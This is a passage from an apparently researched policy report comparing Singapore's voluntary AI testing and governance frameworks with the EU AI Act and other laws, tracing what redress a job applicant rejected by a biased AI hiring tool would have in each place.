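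Asenion took the ratios for this voluntary test from a binding foreign law, New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers that use such software to commission an independent bias audit and publish a summary. The work took about 100 hours of impress.ai's staff time and 120 of Asenion's, with weekly meetings for four months, partly because the product's designers had not built it for outside testing. A software vendor with large customers can spare that much staff time, but it would be a serious burden for a small company.

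### Accredited testers

Companies that want an outside test have had no easy way to tell whether a tester is competent. In May 2026 Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, under which the foundation checks a testing firm's technical skill, track record, finances and capacity. On 14 October IMDA named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Accreditation lasts a year and covers specific kinds of testing, AsiaOne reported.

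Accreditation is free. It does not certify any AI system as safe, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. A test covers only the risks that the parties agreed on and the system as it was on the day of the test, not later updates. The foundation also has members from the market it oversees, including Resaro, which was one of its nine premier members in July 2025. That is a reason to want published criteria and outside review, though it is not evidence of favouritism. The larger limitation is that no company has to hire a tester, accredited or not.

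IMDA's testing guide for AI agents, launched the same day, covers which tools an agent used, what information it accessed and whether it stayed within its permissions (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). Singapore is also trying to turn its methods into an international standard. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes Singapore's proposal to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for common ways of benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. A common method would make results easier to compare and weaken the argument that testing is too immature to require.

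### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

For most of the high-risk uses listed in the EU's AI Act, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The Act lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. In every area except biometrics, the provider follows a procedure called internal control, with no outside assessor. A provider of a biometric system may do the same if it has fully applied the recognised technical standards. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has approved.

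AI systems inside regulated products follow the assessment procedure for the product. For many medical devices, that means an outside assessor.

The vendor of the hypothetical hiring tool would therefore assess itself in either Singapore or the EU. Under the Act's internal control procedure, it would verify that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, check its technical documentation against the rules for high-risk systems, and confirm that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It would then sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark and register the system in an EU database.

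Like AI Verify, the AI Act sets no numerical pass mark for fairness, so a ratio of 0.7 would not automatically keep the tool off the market. But the provider must examine its data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures against them, so recording the problem would not be enough. Under AI Verify, a company may answer No to the equivalent checks and still have a complete report.

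Authorities can also check an EU self-assessment after it is made. The provider must keep its documentation for ten years and hand it over on request. If an authority doubts the assessment, it can investigate and order the provider to correct the system or withdraw it. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. The signed declaration makes the provider legally responsible for its claims. In Singapore, a company that used a test report to mislead customers might break consumer or contract law, but nobody has the job of checking AI Verify reports.

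How much the EU version achieves will depend on whether authorities check the paperwork, since a provider could complete it carelessly and never hear from them. There is no record to judge by because the duty does not yet apply under the amended timetable. The AI Act's advantage here lies in its legal design and has yet to be proven in practice, while Singapore already has outside testers working on real applications.

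### Evidence on uptake

The case for voluntary testing depends on companies doing it. The available figures measure different things, and officials' lists of well-known companies can easily make participation seem wider than it is.

Officials named DBS, HSBC, Visa and Microsoft as adopters of the Model Framework in 2023. IMDA's *Artificial Intelligence in Singapore* describes a collection of use cases that includes all four, along with Google and others. These examples show that large companies could apply the guidance to at least some of their work, but not how many of a bank's AI systems follow it or whether the bank still does. The word "adopter" is also used loosely. *An Exploration of AI Evaluation Regimes in Singapore and Worldwide (Part 1)* (Lai, Lim and colleagues, 2024) called Microsoft, Singapore Airlines and Standard Chartered initial adopters of AI Verify. The foundation lists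 all three among the companies consulted while the tool was in development.

The AI Verify Foundation's membership is larger, but it is weaker evidence of testing because members need not have tested anything. In July 2025 the foundation had nine premier members, including IMDA itself, and more than 180 general members. Companies join to contribute to tools and standards, meet potential customers or support the cause.

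Pilot participation is better evidence because it takes some work. More than 50 companies, including Dell, Hitachi and IBM, took part in the international pilot of AI Verify that began in 2022. A separate group of 17 deployers used outside testers on generative AI in the 2025 assurance pilot. Adding the two numbers would mix different exercises.

The most reliable figure is the number of applications tested. By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 countries or territories, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total appears to include the 17 from the pilot, since the latest group contained 13. Some of the applications were foreign, such as a Thai banking group's internal chatbot. The count excludes companies that ran AI Verify privately, so 30 is a minimum for voluntary testing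 as a whole. X0PA, for example, says it still uses the toolkit to check its shortlisting model for fairness, though its account in the AI Verify Foundation's *Minimising Biases in Hiring* contains no results.

Surveys report much larger numbers, but mostly for AI use. An official survey of the digital economy found that 62.5 per cent of Singapore's larger firms used AI in 2024, as did 14.5 per cent of small and medium-sized enterprises, up from 4.2 per cent a year earlier. A company that uses a chatbot to write emails counts as an AI user, although the 2020 Model Framework doesn't apply to it. These figures therefore don't show what share of companies follow the guidance, and the number of AI users isn't a suitable denominator for calculating it.

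Vendor surveys have further problems. Lai and colleagues cite IBM's Global AI Adoption Index 2023, a poll of more than 8,500 IT professionals in many countries, in which 42 per cent of large companies said they were actively deploying AI and another 40 per cent said they were exploring it. IBM, which commissioned the poll, sells AI systems. Deloitte, which sells advice on AI governance, surveyed nearly 900 senior leaders across the Asia-Pacific region in 2024 and rated the governance of about nine in ten organisations as basic or still in progress. Each result suits its sponsor's business, though that doesn't make either false. The respondents described their own companies, nobody checked their answers, and neither headline figure measures use of Singapore's frameworks.

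The government publishes no figure for how many companies follow the Model Frameworks or have completed an AI Verify assessment. In 2023, the MP See Jinli Jean asked how the government would ensure that companies built around AI joined the foundation. The ministry's written answer, *MCI's Response to PQ on Encouraging Companies to Enrol* (2023), described AI Verify as voluntary and named X0PA as an early adopter, but gave no total. Without any new law, IMDA could survey a random sample of companies that use AI in hiring or lending and ask which checks they had completed and what they changed as a result. This would be far more informative than another list of members.

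The companies that volunteer are unlikely to be typical, since some have a commercial reason to test. Impress.ai found that having evidence ready helped it satisfy corporate customers and close deals faster, which partly supports officials' claim that trust attracts business. But its customers are employers. A rejected job applicant didn't choose the software and can't switch to a competitor, so market pressure protects her only if employers care about the same things she does.

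Research on AI companies' promises elsewhere also suggests that voluntary compliance is uneven. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, based on their public disclosures. The average score was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores could understate what the companies did, because some may have kept their security work private. Outsiders would have no way to know, just as they cannot know what an unpublished AI Verify report contains.

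A legal duty does not guarantee openness either. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers for the audits that New York's hiring law requires and found 18 published reports. The law gives employers so much discretion over whether their software is covered that the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it.

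## Penalties and redress when an AI system does harm

The hypothetical hiring tool described earlier shortlists women at 70 per cent of the rate for men. One of the rejected women thinks she was qualified. It is December 2026, the employer is in Singapore, and she has only a standard rejection email.

### A rejected applicant in Singapore

No Singapore law specifically requires an employer to tell a job applicant that software ranked her. Under the Personal Data Protection Act, she can ask what data the employer holds about her and how it has used that data. But the Act exempts opinion data that an organisation keeps solely to evaluate someone, including for a job, and the employer would probably argue that her ranking is exempt. She could also ask for the human review that the 2020 Model Framework recommends, but the employer could refuse.

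She can complain to the Tripartite Alliance for Fair and Progressive Employment Practices (TAFEP), which is backed by the government, unions and employers and handles complaints under the fair employment guidelines. In November 2024 Patrick Tay asked whether the government would require bias audits of hiring tools or disclosure of their use. Tay is a governing-party MP and, as he declared in his *Speech during the second reading of the Workplace Fairness Bill* (2025), Assistant Secretary-General of the union federation NTUC. In its *Oral Answer to PQ on Guidelines on Employer's use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Ministry of Manpower committed to neither. It said that TAFEP would work with an employer to address such grievances and had so far received no complaints of discrimination arising from AI tools.

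Pritam Singh, then Leader of the Opposition, gave a reason to expect few complaints when he said that workers do not know what an AI system filtered out before anyone read their applications. The exchange is reproduced in the Leader of the Opposition's *Guidelines for Employers' Use of Automated Decision-Making Tools for Hiring or Promotions* (2024). The minister thought overly prescriptive rules on AI would not be practical, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Govt monitoring AI use in HR to ensure regulations remain adequate*.

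The ministry relies on complaints for other kinds of hiring bias. It does not run random audits that compare the ages of applicants, interviewees and people offered jobs, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Random Audit of Companies on Age Distribution* (2026). The same comparison by sex would be the simplest way to find the 0.7 ratio. The Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Number of discrimination complaints* (2026) reported that TAFEP received an average of 296 discrimination complaints of all kinds a year from 2021 to 2025.

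If the ministry finds a breach, it can issue a warning, order corrective courses or bar the company from hiring foreign workers. The Ministry of Manpower's *Data on Complaints Received of and Investigations on Job Listings and Companies* (2024) counted 446 complaints about nationality discrimination in three years and enforcement action against 34 companies. A hiring ban seriously threatens a firm that depends on foreign staff but hardly affects one that employs only Singaporeans. None of these sanctions compensates the applicant or requires the company to reconsider her application.

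The employer's intention also matters. The Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Using AI in hiring practices* (2024) said that the ministry could act against employers that intentionally used AI to discriminate. For unintended bias, it pointed to the Model Frameworks, testing toolkits and TAFEP's work with employers. Most employers with a biased tool probably did not mean to discriminate, so the applicant's case would most likely end in advice to the company.

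### Her position under the Workplace Fairness Act

From the end of 2027, the Workplace Fairness Act will give people a legal claim against employers who discriminate against them, and employers will face administrative fines or, in serious cases, heavier civil penalties, according to Tripartite Alliance Limited's *Are You Ready for the Workplace Fairness Act?* (2026). But the Act's coverage of biased software is limited, because it prohibits decisions made on the ground of characteristics such as sex, race or age but does not cover indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage.

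If the tool used the applicant's sex as an input, she would have a good case. If it marked down gaps in employment, which women have more often than men, the employer could reply that it treated every gap the same way. She might then argue that the tool penalised caregiving, which the Act also protects, but she would have to show that this was why the tool rejected her.

Tan See Leng, then the manpower minister, defended the omission of indirect discrimination in January 2025. In *Second Reading Speech at Workplace Fairness Legislation Bill*, he argued that covering it could create uncertainty and lawsuits, and cited overseas employers whose standardised ability tests were challenged because some racial groups did worse on them. An AI hiring tool is in effect a standardised test, so the government's choice leaves out the kind of bias that such tools are most likely to produce.

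Two opposition MPs objected in the same debate. He Ting Ru questioned the exclusion (Workers' Party, *Workplace Fairness Bill*), and Chua wanted safeguards against both indirect discrimination and AI hiring bias (*Workplace Fairness Bill*). Tan's worry is fair, since employers might drop useful tests for fear of being sued. European equality law addresses this by letting employers defend a test that serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary.

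The new procedure starts with a mediation request to the Commissioner for Workplace Fairness, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann. The compliance vendor VinciWorks says in its guide, *Singapore’s new workplace fairness law*, that an applicant who was not hired must generally raise the dispute within one month. That leaves little time to discover that a tool was involved, let alone how it treated other women.

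If mediation fails, the Employment Claims Tribunals can hear claims of up to S$250,000, and the High Court hears larger ones. Tan said in *2nd Reading Speech at Workplace Fairness (Dispute Resolution) Bill* that the tribunals do not allow lawyers, that their judges lead the questioning, and that most cases end within six months. This should help an applicant who cannot afford a lawyer, and a judge could ask the employer about the tool. She would still have to prove her loss, which is hard when she might not have got the job anyway. The hearing would also be private, so the other 789 women the tool rejected might never learn of her case. If the employer has fewer than 25 staff, the Act will not apply to it, at least until a review five years after the law starts.

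### The ministry's doubts about foreign rules

In May 2026 Tay asked whether Singapore would follow other advanced economies in requiring risk assessments, human oversight and a right to know about employment AI, with penalties for non-compliance. The Ministry of Manpower replied in its *Written Answer to PQ on Strengthening Safeguards for Employment-Related AI* (2026) that the EU and the United States had legislated, while Britain and Australia had issued non-binding guidelines. It said the effectiveness of these measures and their impact on businesses and workers were "not clear", and that the government would study how businesses use AI before choosing an approach.

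The ministry doubted voluntary guidelines as well as binding law, though newspaper readers could easily take its comments as a verdict on binding law alone. If nobody knows whether either works, the uncertainty is no reason to prefer guidelines. Soon afterwards, on 15 July, the prime minister of Australia, one of the ministry's examples, announced mandatory national AI standards, with legislation expected in 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026).

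### The same applicant in the EU

The applicant would have better legal tools in Paris, though most of those she could use today predate the AI Act. The postponement of the Act's high-risk duties is now law. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) identifies the amending measure as Regulation 2026/1744. Employers that use hiring tools therefore do not have to meet the deployer's duties, including notice to candidates, until December 2027.

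The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. If a high-risk system contributed to a decision that had a significant adverse effect on a person, that person can ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right is outside the chapter that legislators postponed, but the rules that define a high-risk system are inside it, so a person who invoked the right in December 2026 would probably fail.

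A rejected job applicant in the EU can already use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If software made the decision alone, she can ask for meaningful information about its logic, demand human intervention and contest the result. The EU's Court of Justice has extended these protections to some cases in which a person formally decides but relies heavily on a computed score. She gets much less protection if a recruiter really weighed her application. She can also complain to the data protection authority, which can fine the company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and she can sue for compensation.

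EU equality law prohibits indirect sex discrimination even if the employer did not intend it. Once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. Those facts are still difficult to get. In 2012, in a case brought by Galina Meister, a rejected applicant, the Court of Justice held that employers need not disclose whom they hired instead, although a court may count a refusal to disclose any information against them.

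The AI Act also lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. People can do this now, but for a hiring tool a complaint is useful mainly against practices that the Act already prohibits. If the software had inferred her emotions from a video interview, for example, the fine could reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Breaches of the high-risk duties will carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent. The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small companies. The money goes to the state, and the AI Act itself gives her no right to compensation.

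| | Singapore now | Singapore from end-2027 | EU now | EU from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Her own data, perhaps without the ranking | The same, plus answers a tribunal obtains | Logic of a fully automated decision | Also notice of the tool and its role |
| Indirect discrimination | No legal claim | Outside the Act | Unlawful unless justified | Unlawful unless justified |
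| Compensation | None under the guidelines | Proven loss | Through data protection or equality law | The same |
| Main sanction on the employer | Ban on hiring foreign workers | Administrative and civil penalties | GDPR fines | Also AI Act fines |

### Criticism of the voluntary model

Singapore's frameworks carry no penalties of their own and give harmed people no general claim to a remedy, so much depends on companies choosing to follow them, as Prabhakar and colleagues point out. They also credit the voluntary approach with faster updates than legislation and with practical guidance for firms. Their assessment framework judges only written policies, so it cannot show whether people in Singapore fare worse. The hiring case suggests that they often would, at least until 2027.

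RSIS's *AI Governance* (2021), a commentary by Teo Yi-Ling, had already described the Model Framework as "merely voluntary" and warned that a light-touch approach might not be viable for much longer. That approach has lasted five more years, and foreign companies have kept investing, so the forecast looks too pessimistic about the economics. The forecast did not address what happens to people harmed by an AI system.

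Allen and colleagues doubt that quasi-regulation can secure accountability in the long term as generative AI spreads, and they suggest stronger accountability measures. They note that Singapore has no product liability law, so an injured person has to rely on contract, negligence or sale-of-goods law. Contract and sale-of-goods law wouldn't help a job applicant rejected by AI software, who has no contract with the vendor and bought nothing from it. The 2024 Model Framework mentions no-fault insurance, which would pay victims without proof of carelessness. This would cover the kind of unforeseeable accident that Cai Yinzhou raised with ministers, but it is still only an idea. The EU, by contrast, has new product liability rules that cover software and apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. These rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so they wouldn't help the rejected applicant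 either.

Manoj Harjani wrote in *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025) that debate has concentrated on unintended bias and given too little attention to people who deliberately misuse or manipulate AI. An attacker might fool a face-recognition lock or a self-driving car, for instance. Singapore has since issued guidance on securing AI agents, so the criticism applies less than it did. Fining the deployer would give it a reason to fix a known weakness, though it would not deter the attacker.

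In *Assurance as Infrastructure*, Lim How Khang, a law and computer science academic at Singapore Management University, broadly supports the government's model but sees a gap in it. A bank or clinic that deploys AI has a regulator, but Lim argues that a failure in the underlying model, or a cyberattack launched from abroad using AI, may involve no deployer in Singapore. Such risks fall to security agencies or future legislation. Binding law closes part of this gap. The EU can fine a foreign developer that sells its model there, and South Korea requires some foreign providers to appoint a local representative. But neither rule would stop a criminal who runs an open model on a private machine.

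Mahapatra (2025), in *Ethical Governance of AI and the Prevention of Digital Authoritarianism*, argues that Singapore's government has great power over technology and weaker checks than liberal democracies, and that the Model Framework does not explicitly address surveillance. Mahapatra recommends independent oversight and public reports on how the government uses AI. Only three of the study's ten interviewees came from Singapore, so it is weak evidence of local opinion, but the legal concern does not depend on the interviews, because the Personal Data Protection Act does not bind public agencies. In January 2021 the government disclosed that police could obtain data from its Covid contact-tracing system, despite earlier assurances that only contact tracers would use the data. Parliament then limited police access to cases of serious crime. An AI law covering all sectors would address this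 concern only if it applied to the state, and the EU's AI Act exempts national security.

Civil-society groups and artists have made narrower demands. AWARE, a women's rights group, campaigned for the Workplace Fairness Act to cover indirect discrimination. In 2024 Singaporean writers objected when the government asked to use their work to train a national language model, partly because the terms on payment and copyright were unclear. They had little legal leverage, because the Copyright Act 2021 lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis. NTUC is harder to count as an outside critic, since it helped design the Workplace Fairness Act and Tay spoke strongly in its favour.

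### Singapore's enforcement record

Defenders of the model reply that Singapore enforces the laws it has. Lim cites penalties totalling S$1 million over the SingHealth data breach and S$27.45 million in penalties that the Monetary Authority of Singapore imposed on nine financial institutions in July 2025. Lim also cites four directives to Meta, Apple and Google under the Online Criminal Harms Act. The first directive, in September 2025, required Meta to act against impersonation scams.

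Lim does not present any of these as an AI case. The SingHealth penalties followed a cyberattack on patient records, and the nine institutions had weak controls against money laundering. Scammers may use AI to impersonate people, but the directives govern what platforms do about scams, whether or not they involve AI. Singapore's regulators have a stronger record of investigating and punishing large companies than regulators in many countries with AI laws, but these cases are not evidence that they can find a biased model or have looked for one.

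In February 2026 Cai Yinzhou asked how the government would audit AI models available in Singapore for compliance with the Model Framework. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information mentioned the framework, AI Verify and the online safety laws, but did not describe an audit. Without a duty to comply, an official auditor would have nothing to enforce. But the government could still audit a sample of hiring tools to find out quickly whether its guidance works.

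### Binding rules elsewhere

There has been little time to see how well the EU's AI Act works. Authorities have been able to fine companies for prohibited practices since August 2025 and developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, but they cannot yet enforce the duties on hiring tools.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It treats hiring as a high-impact use that requires risk management, human oversight and explanations. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about US$20,000, which would do little to deter a large employer. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. A rejected Korean applicant may get more help from the country's data protection law, which lets people ask for an explanation of fully automated decisions.

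China has no single AI law, but Prabhakar and colleagues describe binding rules on synthetic media, generative services and labels for AI-made content, most of them aimed at services for the public. These rules would hardly apply to an employer's internal hiring tool, although China's personal information law lets people demand an explanation when an automated decision greatly affects them. Enforcement can be vigorous. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign, the internet regulator reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products. But the regulator also censors political speech, so its record is a poor guide to how an AI regulator would behave elsewhere. That record also supports Mahapatra's fear of what a strong regulator can do.

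Vietnam's AI Law requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems. Simmons & Simmons report that the official list, published on 30 June 2026, covers education, ethnic and religious affairs, healthcare, banking, the courts and transport. Hiring is not on the list, so the high-risk rules would not help a rejected job applicant, though they might help someone refused a loan by software. Most listed systems must comply by 1 March 2027, but some existing ones in health, education and finance have until September.

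New York City has the longest record with a binding rule on hiring tools, having enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Employers must publish a bias audit every year and give candidates at least ten business days' notice. Fines run from US$500 to US$1,500 per violation. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool.

Wright and colleagues found few published audits and could not tell whether the other companies were evading the law or had lawfully published nothing. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported in an official audit that the city's enforcement agency had received only two complaints in about two years. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Most of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint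 line never reached the right office.

New York's experience gives some support to the manpower ministry's doubts, since passing a law did not make most employers open about their tools. But this was because New York, like Singapore, waits for complaints from people who seldom know they have anything to complain about. The Comptroller's staff found the possible violations by looking for them instead of waiting for complaints.

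Older discrimination law has posed a bigger threat to American vendors. Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination, saying that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through companies using its software. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim, which alleges that the software's recommendations disadvantaged older people as a group. Mobley did not need an AI statute to sue, which supports Singapore's reliance on general law. But his age claim rests on indirect discrimination, which Singapore's Workplace Fairness Act leaves out.
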